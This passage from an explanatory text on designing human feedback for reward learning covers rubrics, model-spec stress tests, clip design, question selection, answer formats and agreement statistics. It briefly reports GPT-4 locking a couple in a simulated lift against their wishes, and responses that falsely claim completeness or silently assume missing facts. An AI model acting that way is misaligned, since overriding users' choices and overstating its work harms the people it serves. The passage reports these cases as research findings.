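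To test whether people could use the rubrics, the researchers drew 100 pairs of responses at random and asked two annotators with experience in evaluating language models to choose the better one. With the human-written rubrics, the annotators' choices matched the benchmark's preferred response 92.0 per cent of the time. With rubrics written by the language model Gemini, they matched 61.0 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

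The test had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't show how much a good rubric improves on people's unaided judgment. The pairs were also unusually hard, since the researchers had selected many of them because the worse response looked better, for instance by being at least one and a half times as long. But both sets of rubrics were lists of explicit checks, and the 31-point gap between them shows that this format alone doesn't make a rubric good.

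Some of the generated rubrics were clear but wrong. One user asked for a program that would translate every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the response to admit this and to state which queries it could handle. The generated rubric required particular software libraries and a complete solution, so it favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle every query. Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that assumed 3 per cent.

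Annotators using these generated rubrics could agree perfectly and still choose the worse response every time. In both examples, the author of the rubric had to notice something that the request didn't mention. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54 per cent of the requirements that the experts had listed. When the model Gemini 3 Flash judged responses using generated rubrics, its accuracy stayed at about 57 per cent however many it used. With human-written checks, its accuracy rose from 75 per cent with two checks to 85 per cent with eight.

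Even a good rubric needs a rule for combining the checks. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ARISE-RL*, use a typical one to train agents that do research and plan trips:

$$r=\alpha s+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[s=1]$$

Here *s* is the share of checks that the agent's work passes, and the last term is a bonus for passing all of them. With α = 0.5 and five checks, passing four earns 0.4 and passing all five earns 1. Each of the first four checks passed adds 0.1, and the last one, whichever it is, adds 0.6. All checks count equally, so forgetting a safety warning lowers the score as much as forgetting a heading. The formula replaces the weighing that annotators used to do in their heads with weights that are consistent and visible, but somebody still has to decide whether those weights are sensible.

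*RubricBench* shows what can happen when a rubric has no such rule. In one request, a real National Football League (NFL) quarterback and a screenplay format were both essential. Neither response named a real NFL quarterback, so the judge model picked the one that passed more of the other checks. For another request, both responses passed every check, and the judge broke the tie with a consideration that wasn't in the rubric. A human annotator could easily do the same. Designers can prevent this by marking which checks are essential, saying what to do if both responses fail one, and naming a tie-breaker, as the Hopper instructions did in 2017.

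### Stress-testing published rules

Companies that develop language models publish specifications of how the models should behave, and these can be far longer than any contractor's instructions. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps and contradictions in OpenAI's specification. They worked in four steps:

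1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values.
2. Language models then rewrote the requests so that the user leaned towards one value or the other. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.
3. Twelve models answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers set aside the requests on which the scores varied most.
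4. Three models read OpenAI's whole specification and judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it.

In one request, a user wants a paragraph, for a board meeting, promising a 50 per cent saving from moving to cloud computing, with no caveats. A model has to choose between doing the task as asked and serving the company's interests.

The judges found that all five models' answers broke the rules for 1.1 per cent of randomly sampled requests, and for 5.1 per cent of requests on which the OpenAI models had disagreed strongly with each other. When five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may not allow any good answer, so these requests are a good place to look for contradictions. For some of them, refusing violated the principle "assume best intentions", while helping violated a safety rule.

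The three judges often disagreed about what the specification required. Across 5,000 answers, the three possible pairs of judges gave the same verdict 68, 72 and 77 per cent of the time. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations rather than mistakes. In one case, a user asked how a bank assesses loan applications, and the model answered with a simplified example. One judge accepted the answer as educational, but another considered it financial advice and objected because it had no disclaimer.

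The specification also left out distinctions that matter to users. When someone in a dangerous neighbourhood asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others did not, but the judges rated them all equally compliant. An annotator with only this specification would have no basis for preferring the more useful answer.

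These figures don't show how often the specification fails in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models being judged. Still, the procedure is useful for a smaller project. Designers can pick two aims from their criterion, invent a clip that forces a choice between them, and see whether several people who read the instructions make the same choice.

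### Borrowing from the law

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts two legal methods for handling ambiguous rules to written rules for AI. One is to revise a rule when people interpret it differently, as government agencies do when they turn a vague statute into detailed regulations. The other is to leave the rule unchanged and give the people applying it instructions for interpreting it, like the canons of interpretation that judges use.

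Their opening example shows why ranking rules isn't always enough. They gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which are strictly ranked. The first forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple who hadn't heard about a lockdown for a deadly virus wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them, and let them out only when it decided that keeping them there would do more harm. The laws put safety before obedience, but didn't specify whether "harm" included being trapped in a lift.

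He and colleagues tested both methods on 5,000 scenarios taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A panel of language models judged whether responses complied with the rules, and the researchers measured the panel's disagreement as entropy. If a share *p* of the panel judges that a response complies, the entropy is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a panel's votes between two options, in bits, is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.47 when nine out of ten do, and 1 when the panel splits evenly. Changing the criterion and adding a note on how to read it each reduced this entropy significantly. The note may be especially useful to designers who can't change a criterion halfway through a project.

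Several other legal doctrines have obvious uses in annotation:

| Legal doctrine | What it could mean for annotators |
|---|---|
| Absurdity: a court may set a provision aside if it leads to a result no reasonable person could accept | Follow the question and flag the pair when a rule gives a plainly wrong answer |
| Irreconcilability: if two provisions truly contradict each other, neither applies | Don't pick one of the two rules yourself; report the contradiction |
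| Void for vagueness: a law must be clear enough to guide behaviour | Designers delete criteria such as "most worthwhile" if annotators can't apply them |
| Precedent: courts follow earlier rulings | Consult a shared file of decided cases |

### When agreement rises and accuracy doesn't

He and colleagues measured whether the panel agreed, not whether it was right, and a rewritten rule can lead every judge to the same mistake. Han and Kim (2026) tested for this in *Agreement Without Alignment* by comparing the judges' verdicts with human ratings that they hadn't used to rewrite the rules.

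Five language models scored news summaries using the same written criteria. The researchers identified the clauses on which the models disagreed most, and one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote them, sometimes adding examples. Agreement among the models rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect, so the method had found the clauses causing the disagreement. But the models' scores came no closer to the ratings of human experts. The correlation with those ratings changed by −0.007, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so any improvement must have been small. In medical conversations and everyday chat, the rewriting had no clear effect on agreement among the models or with human ratings.

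*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) reports something similar for legal texts, using a panel of language models that decided which requirements an automated checker could verify. A fuller rubric reduced the share of disputed requirements by 31 percentage points for the European Union's AI Act and by 20 points for the rules of FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States. In the 71 cases that the rubric settled, the panel was right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a majority vote without the rubric. When the researchers replaced the rubric's eight worked examples with eight others that were equally correct, the rubric settled a partly different set of cases, and the panel was right in 76 per cent of them. Examples make a rule easier to apply, but the choice of examples can change how people interpret the rule.

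These judges were language models, and people may respond differently to clearer rules. But the two people who worked with Gemini's rubrics in *RubricBench* had the same problem. To find out whether a rewrite helped, a designer should therefore compare the new answers with an independent standard. In the strategy game, the designer could play a few dozen of the positions to the end. For a chatbot, the best available standard may be the judgment of a few people who have studied each case at length.

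Each new rule can also conflict with the existing ones. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer cases uncovered but will probably create more conflicts, while making the principles narrower reduces conflicts but leaves more cases uncovered. Ranking the rules can settle conflicts, as it did for Hopper, but only if the higher rule is more important in every case. The first draft for the strategy game didn't meet this condition, because it put the safety of Blue's town first even when Blue was about to win.

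### What to leave to judgment

Rules work best where the right answer doesn't depend on weighing one thing against another. Annotators can apply rules such as "judge only what you see" and "a capture that can't be stopped counts as a win" to any clip, and a designer can check whether they did.

A fixed order of priorities works badly when the right trade-off changes from case to case. In the strategy game, no fixed exchange rate between farms and soldiers is right for every position, just as chess has no fixed rate between material and king safety. Suppose that soldiers matter more in some position. If annotators judge the position as a whole, perhaps 70 per cent of them choose correctly, and the reward model learns the right preference, though it needs more answers. If a rule puts farms first, everyone chooses wrongly, and collecting more answers only strengthens the reward model's wrong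 preference. So when neither player has a forced win, it would be better to drop the second priority, list the features that matter and let annotators judge Blue's chances. This works only if most annotators judge well, which is a reason to use experienced players.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that a principle such as "avoid harm" doesn't settle every borderline case, so somebody has to interpret it each time. He et al. add that legislators sometimes leave a law vague on purpose because they can't foresee every situation. But courts keep interpretation under control through appeals and precedents, which annotation projects usually lack.

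The rules should also leave disagreements about values open, unless the designers mean to settle them. If annotators disagree about how close a vehicle may pass to a sheep, a two-metre minimum will make their answers consistent, but those answers will reflect the opinion of whoever chose the distance. That can be legitimate, such as when the company is responsible for the sheep, but the designers should then present the rule as their decision, not as a clarification.

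Decisions left to judgment can still be recorded. Buyl and colleagues want datasets to include the reasons for difficult decisions. A project could ask annotators to name the consideration that decided each flagged pair, have one person rule on recurring cases, and add the rulings to the shared file. A bad early ruling can mislead everyone who later consults the file, so each entry should be marked as a matter of fact or of value. The designers can use finished games to check a ruling about farms and soldiers, but not one about how close the vehicle may come to the sheep.

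## Choosing what to show and which answers to allow

Annotators can apply a criterion only to what they can see. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on tasks whose standard scores subtracted points for large torques, the twisting forces in the joints. They removed this penalty because annotators can't see torques in a video. Designers who care about torques would have to show them on the screen.

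### How long a clip should be

A single frame of the driving game shows where the vehicle is but not where it's heading. A longer clip shows direction and consequences, but the annotator's single answer then covers more decisions. If a vehicle drives well for twenty moves and badly for five, the annotator still gives one answer, and the reward model needs training on many other clips to identify which moves affected that answer.

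Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. In the robot tasks, getting the same results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons. In the Atari games, people often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context.

The researchers chose the clip length by timing the annotators. Even very short clips took a while to understand, but for longer clips the judging time grew roughly linearly with length. They aimed for the shortest clip at which this growth had begun. Suppose half-second and one-second clips both take three seconds to judge, and each further second of video adds two seconds. Cutting clips below one second would save no time, so the researchers would choose one second. In practice, they used 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 for the Atari games.

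The rule saves annotators' time, but it doesn't account for whether they understand the clip in the same way. The confusing Qbert clips were the standard Atari length. Where the clip ends also matters, especially for questions about value. If a chess clip stops after White takes a knight but before Black takes one back, White appears to be a knight ahead. It makes sense to let such an exchange finish, even if the clips then differ in length.

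### Starting both clips in the same state

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips that generally began in different states, and said this made the answers harder to interpret. If one vehicle starts two squares from the goal and the other ten, an annotator who prefers the first clip may be judging the driving or the head start.

Starting both segments from the same state removes this problem, including the bias Knox and colleagues measured, without any instruction. But partial return and regret can still rank the segments in opposite orders, as they did for the detour for coins and the direct route, which both began four moves from the goal.

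In chess or a simulator, designers can save a position and let the agent play on from it twice. A physical robot can rarely return to exactly the same state. Two answers from a language model to the same request automatically share a start. However, pairs that share a start never show which of two starting positions is better. Designers who want to know that should ask about the positions themselves.

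A few seconds of lead-in can also help by showing how fast a vehicle is moving or what was logged earlier. But annotators may judge the lead-in as well, so the screen should mark where the part to be judged begins.

### Questions that people can answer

An agent produces far more clips than anyone can judge, so software has to choose which pairs to show. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. In its example, a household robot has to learn how fast it should reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split the possibilities in half, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

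Volume removal, a popular method at the time, looked for the question whose answer would rule out the most candidate reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question comparing two identical clips gets the highest possible score under its formula, even though the answer can't reveal anything. The method had worked in practice only because the software usually failed to find this top-scoring question.

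They proposed choosing questions by information gain instead:

$$\text{gain}(Q)=H(q\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[H(q\mid\omega,Q)\right]$$

*Q* is the question, *q* is the annotator's answer, and ω is a candidate reward function. *H* is entropy in bits, which the previous section used to measure disagreement among the panels of judges. The first term is the uncertainty in the algorithm's prediction of the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the annotator's reward function were known, and it is high when she would find the choice hard.

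Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions and two questions:

| | Chance of "left" under the first reward function | Chance of "left" under the second | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy once the reward function is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Question B | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

An answer of "left" to question B raises the probability of the first reward function from 50 to 90 per cent, while the same answer to question A leaves it at 50. Yet an algorithm that ranks questions only by how uncertain the answer is ranks the two questions equally, because "left" has a 50 per cent chance in both cases before the annotator answers.

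Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed. This method would select question B over question A, because the models all predict 50 per cent for A but contradict each other about B. Christiano and colleagues thought it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the information they provide, but left that to later work.

Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain with 15 people in simulations of driving and of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal, without knowing which was which. After each question, participants rated its ease on a seven-point scale. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they were also significantly less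 likely to say that they couldn't tell the clips apart. At the end, participants preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions.

Choosing questions by information gain avoids items that are hard to judge, but it doesn't clarify the criterion. To encourage consistent answers, the researchers had each participant rank a plain-language list of features before starting. Without that step, an ambiguous question can look like an excellent one. Suppose that half of the annotators count points and always pick the coin, while the other half judge decisions and always pick the road. Each of them finds the choice easy, and the algorithm, which fits one reward function to everybody's answers, may treat the pair like question B. Some answers then support one reward function and some support the other, and more questions of this kind won't resolve the conflict.

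Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also depends on an accurate model of the annotator. If the software keeps leaving out hard questions, the reward model may learn little about close trade-offs, where designers might most need it.

An extension of the method subtracts a penalty from each question's gain and stops asking when the penalty exceeds the gain for every question. If designers set the penalty at 0.1 bits for the time an answer takes, question B is worth asking, but a question with chances of 60 and 40 per cent isn't, because its gain is only 0.03 bits.

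The cost can also favour pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which Bıyık and colleagues thought might be easier to interpret, though they tested this only with simulated users. Such a pair makes it fairly clear what the annotator is judging. But a choice between two robots that differ only in speed can't show how many broken plates the annotator would accept for a faster robot, so a project would also need pairs that differ in more than one feature.

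### What each form of answer makes explicit

The permitted answers determine how much designers learn about the annotator's reasoning. In the table, clip A shows the detour for coins and clip B shows the direct route.

| Form of answer | Example | What it makes explicit | What it leaves open | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | "B is good" | Whether one clip or step meets a standard | What the standard is | One key press |
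| Choice with "tie" | "They're equal" | That no difference matters | Why they are equal | One key press |
| Choice with "can't tell" | "I can't tell" | That the annotator has no judgment to give | Whether the clip or the instructions caused this | One key press |
| Strength of preference | "B is slightly better" | How far apart the clips are | What "slightly" means | One key press, after a little more thought |
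| Deciding feature | "B, because it gets closer to the goal" | Which reading the annotator used | How she would weigh that feature against others | One more click |
| Free text | "The first three moves go the wrong way" | Which moments were good or bad | What the words refer to | Perhaps a minute |

A label of "good" can apply to a decision or to a situation. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) asks about the two separately. A vehicle that is far from the goal but driving towards it takes a good action in a bad state. This is the distinction between regret and value, in words that an amateur can use. People's standards for "good" can still shift, however. Xiao and colleagues allow for people changing their labels as they come to expect more of the agent, as the dog trainers did.

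Their agent averaged about 180 points in the Atari game Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert. But it trained on the game's score as well as the labels, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done with the labels alone. People could also press "not sure" or skip the rest of a recording, which saved time but didn't train the agent.

A tie can mean that two clips are exactly equal or that the difference is too small to notice. Christiano and colleagues' formula pushes the two sums together whenever an annotator presses "tie". Bıyık and colleagues instead include a smallest noticeable difference, δ:

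$$P(\text{1 over 2})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+R_2-R_1}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(\text{1 over 2})\,P(\text{2 over 1})$$

*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the clips' total rewards. With δ = 1, an annotator who sees two clips with equal totals will call them about equal 46 per cent of the time and pick each one 27 per cent of the time. If one clip's total is three points higher, she'll pick it 88 per cent of the time and call the two about equal 10 per cent of the time. In simulations, the "about equal" option reduced the number of wrong answers.

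Labelers need rules for when to answer "can't tell". In the 2017 Pendulum task, the pole often left the screen. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer a clip with a visible pole that hadn't fallen to one where the pole was out of sight, and expected many "can't tell" answers otherwise. They also asked the Atari contractors to use "can't tell" as little as possible, which saves data but may lead contractors to guess when they are unsure.

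Designers can learn more by offering two buttons, "I can't see what happened" and "The instructions don't settle this", however the algorithm later uses the answers. They can then tell whether a comparison needs a better clip or a better criterion.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer brings back part of the problem with scores. Suppose the designers record "slightly better" as a 75 per cent preference and "clearly better" as 95 per cent. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts "slightly better" into a lead of 1.1 points and "clearly better" into a lead of 2.9. The designers set these numbers, but each annotator decides for herself when a difference stops being slight.

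Asking annotators which feature decided their choice is often the easiest way to find out how they read the question. If one ticks "collected more coins" and another ticks "got closer to the goal", the designers can see that the two were answering different questions. The list of features can suggest reasons annotators hadn't considered, so they should make their choice before seeing it, and it should include "something else".

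### Turning comments into labels

Free text gives the most information per answer, but it has to be interpreted. Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) used a language model for this in *From Words To Rewards*. Their 26 participants saw a map with a few pieces of furniture, a target path and the route an agent had taken. The agent made ten moves, each to the right or up, and didn't know the target path.

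The procedure had four steps:

1. The participant wrote a comment on the agent's route, such as "Go above the clock".
2. GPT-4o received the comment, the route and the positions of the furniture. It decided whether the comment judged a past move or suggested a new one.
3. It then labelled particular squares as good or bad.
4. The agent updated its estimate of the reward on those squares and planned a new route.

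After four rounds, the researchers checked how many agents followed the target path exactly. They tested comments against ordinary comparisons and against a simpler method that scored a comment's tone and applied that score to the whole route. They also simulated feedback from the true reward.

| Feedback | Runs | Agents that found the exact path |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, with instructions on phrasing | 51 | 25.5% |
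| Comments, without those instructions | 45 | 0% |
| Comparisons | 56 | 0% |
| Tone of the comment only | 41 | 0% |
| True reward for each square (simulated) | 50 | 25.0% |
| True total for the route (simulated) | 50 | 0% |

Comments led to significantly fewer steps off the path than comparisons did when participants had instructions on phrasing, but not when they had none (*p* = 0.55). The instructions told people to refer to numbered steps and furniture and to avoid mentioning earlier attempts, the target path or directions such as "turn right". Without them, one participant wrote that the agent should follow the grey path to the star, but the language model had no information about either.

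Finding the exact path is a hard test for comparisons, because four choices between two routes can distinguish at most 16 possibilities, while ten moves right or up allow as many as 1,024 sequences. The experiment also gave each method the same number of answers, not the same amount of time. Participants each gave about 30 answers in roughly half an hour, though this average includes comparisons. At that rate, four answers take about four minutes, in which the 2017 contractors could have made 48 to 80 comparisons. Comments might still do better given equal time, especially since they can refer to squares the agent has never visited, but the experiment doesn't show this.

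The target path was on the screen, so participants did not have to decide what was good. The study tested whether they could express a clear criterion, and even that was difficult. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared the labels derived from different people's comments on the same maps. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of labels, the average overlap was 0.10 without instructions and 0.22 with them. Overlap also falls when people comment on different squares, so these low figures exaggerate how much they disagreed.

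Some of the ambiguity was now in the comment instead of the question. "To the left of the lamp is good" could be praise for a past move or a recommendation for a future one. When the researchers gave the same comments to five language models, at least three agreed on 48.5 per cent of the resulting labels without instructions and 73.3 per cent with them. Labels that all five models produced were correct 84 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for labels that only one produced.

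The researchers suggest keeping only labels that most models agree on, which would work around the ambiguity. A project could reduce the ambiguity by asking the annotator which meaning she intended when a comment is unclear.

### Asking for more or less of something

*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) lets users ask for more or less of an attribute, which is a nameable property of behaviour such as softness or step size. A person who can't define a good walk may still know that a robot should tread more softly at night.

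The people who build the agent rank clips by one attribute at a time. They answer "Which clip is softer?" instead of "Which clip is better?", so they don't have to weigh softness against speed. From these rankings, a model uses the Bradley-Terry formula to learn to score how strongly a clip shows each attribute. A second model then learns rewards for behaviour with any requested combination of strengths. When a user asks for more softness, the software searches the upper part of the remaining range of softness levels. If each answer halves the range, four answers can identify one of ten levels.

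Guan and colleagues tested two versions of the method on four simulated tasks with nine attributes in all. For each task, they drew 20 target behaviours at random and counted the answers needed to reach them. Depending on the task and version, 55 to 100 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the successful ones took 2.5 to 12 answers on average. With ordinary comparisons, successful attempts took 85 to 162 answers, and only one of the 20 targets was reached in the simulated snake task.

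The method needs about 200 labelled clips before it can serve its first user, so it saves effort through reuse of the attributes. Both versions struggled with extreme requests, such as very soft movement, and sometimes stopped responding to further answers. The researchers supplied the targets, so the test left out the hardest step for a real user, working out what she wants.

A user who asks for "more" or "less" of an attribute doesn't need a fixed standard, because she only has to compare the agent's behaviour with what she would like. But she can ask only for attributes that the builders have taught the model, and their idea of an attribute such as softness may differ from hers. The method is also better suited to adjusting an agent's style than to improving its performance. For example, a chess player could ask for more king safety and get it, but the agent might then lose more games.

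### Questions put back to the annotator

Sometimes annotators have to judge by a word they haven't thought through. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a chat system that helps people work out what they mean by such a word. In their first study, 21 people decided whether an agent picking apples behaved "respectfully" towards its neighbours, who each owned an orchard.

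The system showed each person a varied set of clips and asked them to judge each one and briefly explain why. A language model guessed which feature the person had based their judgments on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. It also suggested other features, such as stealing apples or picking up rubbish. The person could correct the guess, adopt a suggestion and explain the first clips again. The system then asked about the clip it was least sure of.

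People used 12 different features to define respect. One person cared only about whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others considered several features. A list of these features could become the first draft of a shared criterion, or it could show that people disagree about values and that no shared wording will satisfy everyone.

The dialogue took 16 minutes on average, ranging from 7 to 31. Afterwards, each participant labelled 50 clips, and the researchers tested how well a language model could predict 20 of these labels. They used balanced accuracy, which weights "respectful" and "disrespectful" equally, so that guessing scores 50 per cent. The model scored 68 per cent with the whole dialogue and 59 per cent with only the first explanations. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels also scored 59 per cent. At the participants' average pace, 30 labels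 took about eight minutes, half as long as the dialogue.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reflection, because the full dialogue also included more explanations and judgments than the first part, which might have helped too.

The dialogue may also steer people. If the system suggests that picking up rubbish is respectful, a person who had never considered it may adopt the idea. She will then use it when she labels the 50 clips, and the model will predict her labels well, so we can't tell from high accuracy whether the dialogue uncovered her view or created it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) acknowledge in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* that users construct their preferences during such dialogues. That may be what a user wants from a personal assistant, but it's a problem for a project meant to measure opinions people already hold.

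Designers can test whether suggestions steer people by giving different ones to randomly chosen groups. If the group that heard about rubbish then counts it more often than the other groups do, the suggestion had an effect.

### Breaking a judgment into parts

Questions about value are often hard because they combine several judgments. Take the chess position in which White wins after a rook sacrifice if it finds five good moves. "What is this position worth?" can be split into two questions:

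1. Does White win if it finds the moves?
2. How often will the player who continues the game find them?

The annotators who answered 0.90 and −0.40 both say yes to the first question. They answer the second with 95 and 30 per cent, because one imagined an expert playing and the other imagined the agent. The disagreement is now easy to find, and the designers can remove it by specifying which player to imagine. A program can then use the formula for value to combine the two answers.

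Splitting a judgment into smaller questions adds time. At three to five seconds per answer, five questions take 15 to 25 seconds, and hard questions take longer. Like the checks in a rubric, the questions also have to cover everything that matters, and they need a rule for combining their answers.

Software can help with some of the parts. To answer the second question, an annotator could watch the agent continue from the position ten times. Three wins would suggest a 30 per cent chance of winning, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. In chess, the designers could use these results without an annotator. With a cleaning robot, the annotator can see from the continuations what happens next, but she still has to judge whether the result is good.

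Help of this kind can change which question annotators answer without anyone noticing. For example, a Stockfish evaluation shown on the screen assumes nearly perfect play, even if annotators are asked about the current agent. They will probably follow the number, as annotators mostly did in the display experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. The numbers in that experiment were correct, but people may well follow incorrect ones too.

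Designers can measure this by recording the annotator's answer before and after she sees the help. Doing so for every item would nearly double the work, so they should use a random sample. The sample should include some items on which the designers know the helper is wrong, because an annotator who agrees with a correct helper could be either judging well or deferring.

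## Testing the specification before collecting labels at scale

The people who write a feedback specification know what they mean by it, so they are poor judges of whether it is clear. In a pilot, a few annotators who know only what is in the instructions label the same items, and label some items more than once. The writers then look at where the labels differ before paying for thousands more.

Survey researchers routinely test their questions this way, and RLHF has a lot in common with a survey. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, point out that both collect, filter and combine people's judgments. They conclude that current RLHF projects fall short of survey standards, particularly in construct validity (whether the question measures the intended concept), in defining whose judgments count, and in combining and interpreting the answers. A pilot mostly tests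 construct validity. Its participants should come from the same pool as the eventual annotators, because the designers' colleagues know things that the instructions leave out.

Projects that hire experts need a pilot too. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), designers often leave the criterion open when annotators are experts, because they don't think they should tell experts what to consider. But experts also take shortcuts, for example when judging citation quality.

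### What to put in the pilot

Suppose the designers of the strategy game with Blue and Red want to test their revised criterion. They could recruit eight annotators for two sessions a week apart, and include the following:

1. Several annotators per item. In the first session, all eight judge the same 100 pairs of clips, including some pairs that the likely readings of the question rank in opposite orders.
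2. Repeated items. In the second session, each annotator judges 40 of those pairs again.
3. Swapped order. In half of the repeats, the left and right clips change places. If an annotator repeats 90 per cent of her choices when the clips stay put but only 75 per cent when they swap, the side of the screen is probably affecting her answers.
4. Reworded items. Another 20 pairs return with a change that shouldn't matter. For a chatbot, this could be the same request in other words. In the strategy game, the designers could mirror the map.
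5. Cycles. The first 100 pairs include ten sets of three clips in which each clip meets both of the others. An annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has given answers that no single score per clip can explain.
6. Interviews. Each annotator first explains in her own words what the question asked, and then talks through some pairs on which the group split. Asking in this order keeps the disputed pairs from influencing her explanation.

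Each annotator gives 160 answers, which takes 8 to 13 minutes at the 2017 contractors' pace of three to five seconds per answer. The interview takes additional time.

Rewording a question can accidentally change its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are different questions, because the second adds a criterion. An annotator who answers them differently isn't being inconsistent.

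The pilot needs several annotators and repeated items to distinguish consistent differences between annotators from variation in one annotator's answers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with people who label factual claims twice. One annotator calls a correct claim about vitamin D true both times, while another calls it false both times. For the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, one annotator answers "true" and later "false", perhaps because she was tired. If each person answered only once, the pilot might record one "true" and one "false" for both claims.

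### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators judge 100 pairs and answer as follows:

| | Second annotator chooses left | Second annotator chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator chooses left | 40 | 14 |
| First annotator chooses right | 14 | 32 |

They agree on 72 pairs, but they would also have agreed on many pairs by guessing. Each of them chose left 54 times and right 46 times. Two people who guessed at those rates would both choose left 0.54 × 0.54 = 29.2 per cent of the time and both choose right 0.46 × 0.46 = 21.2 per cent of the time, which makes 50.3 per cent after rounding. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

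$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.72-0.503}{1-0.503}=0.44$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when the annotators agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when they always agree. A value of 0.44 means that they achieved 44 per cent of the possible improvement over chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If two annotators each mark 5 of 100 responses as harmful but only one response is marked by both, they agree on 92 responses. If each had picked 5 at random, they would have agreed on 90.5 on average, so kappa is only 0.16. When software randomly places clips on the left or right, chance agreement stays close to 50 per cent and kappa adds little to the raw percentage.

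Neither figure explains why the annotators disagree. They could be careless, have no opinion, read the question differently or want different things.

### Comparing annotators with themselves

Retest consistency, which is how often an annotator gives the same answer when shown the same item again, narrows down the causes of disagreement. Suppose both annotators repeat 90 per cent of their answers but agree with each other on only 72 per cent. If they read the question the same way and had the same values and error rates, they should agree about 90 per cent of the time, because the second annotator's answer would be like a second answer from the first. Random slips can't explain the 18-point gap, because they would have lowered retest consistency as well.

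More precisely, let *p* be the probability that the first annotator chooses left on a given pair, and *q* the probability that the second does. If their answers on different occasions are independent, then

$$\underbrace{\frac{p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2}{2}}_{\text{average retest consistency}}-\underbrace{\left[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\right]}_{\text{agreement}}=(p-q)^2$$

Averaged over all pairs, the gap is therefore zero only if the two annotators have the same tendencies on every pair. The gap in the example would arise if each annotator had a settled answer to every pair but slipped about 5 per cent of the time, and their settled answers were opposite on 22.5 per cent of pairs. They would agree 10 per cent of the time on those pairs and 90 per cent of the time on the rest, or 72 per cent of the time overall.

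Since a square can't be negative, agreement shouldn't exceed retest consistency, apart from sampling error. If agreement is clearly higher, the annotators have changed between sessions. They may have learned the game better, or raised their standards together after seeing stronger play.

Memory can make retest consistency look too high. Suppose an annotator would repeat 80 per cent of her answers if she judged each pair afresh, but she remembers half of her earlier answers and repeats them. Her measured consistency is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90 per cent. The real gap in the example would then be 8 points instead of 18, and the designers would blame different readings for what was mostly uncertainty. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, preferably in separate sessions, and waiting one to two weeks for the most thorough tests. However,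 people may change their minds during a long delay.

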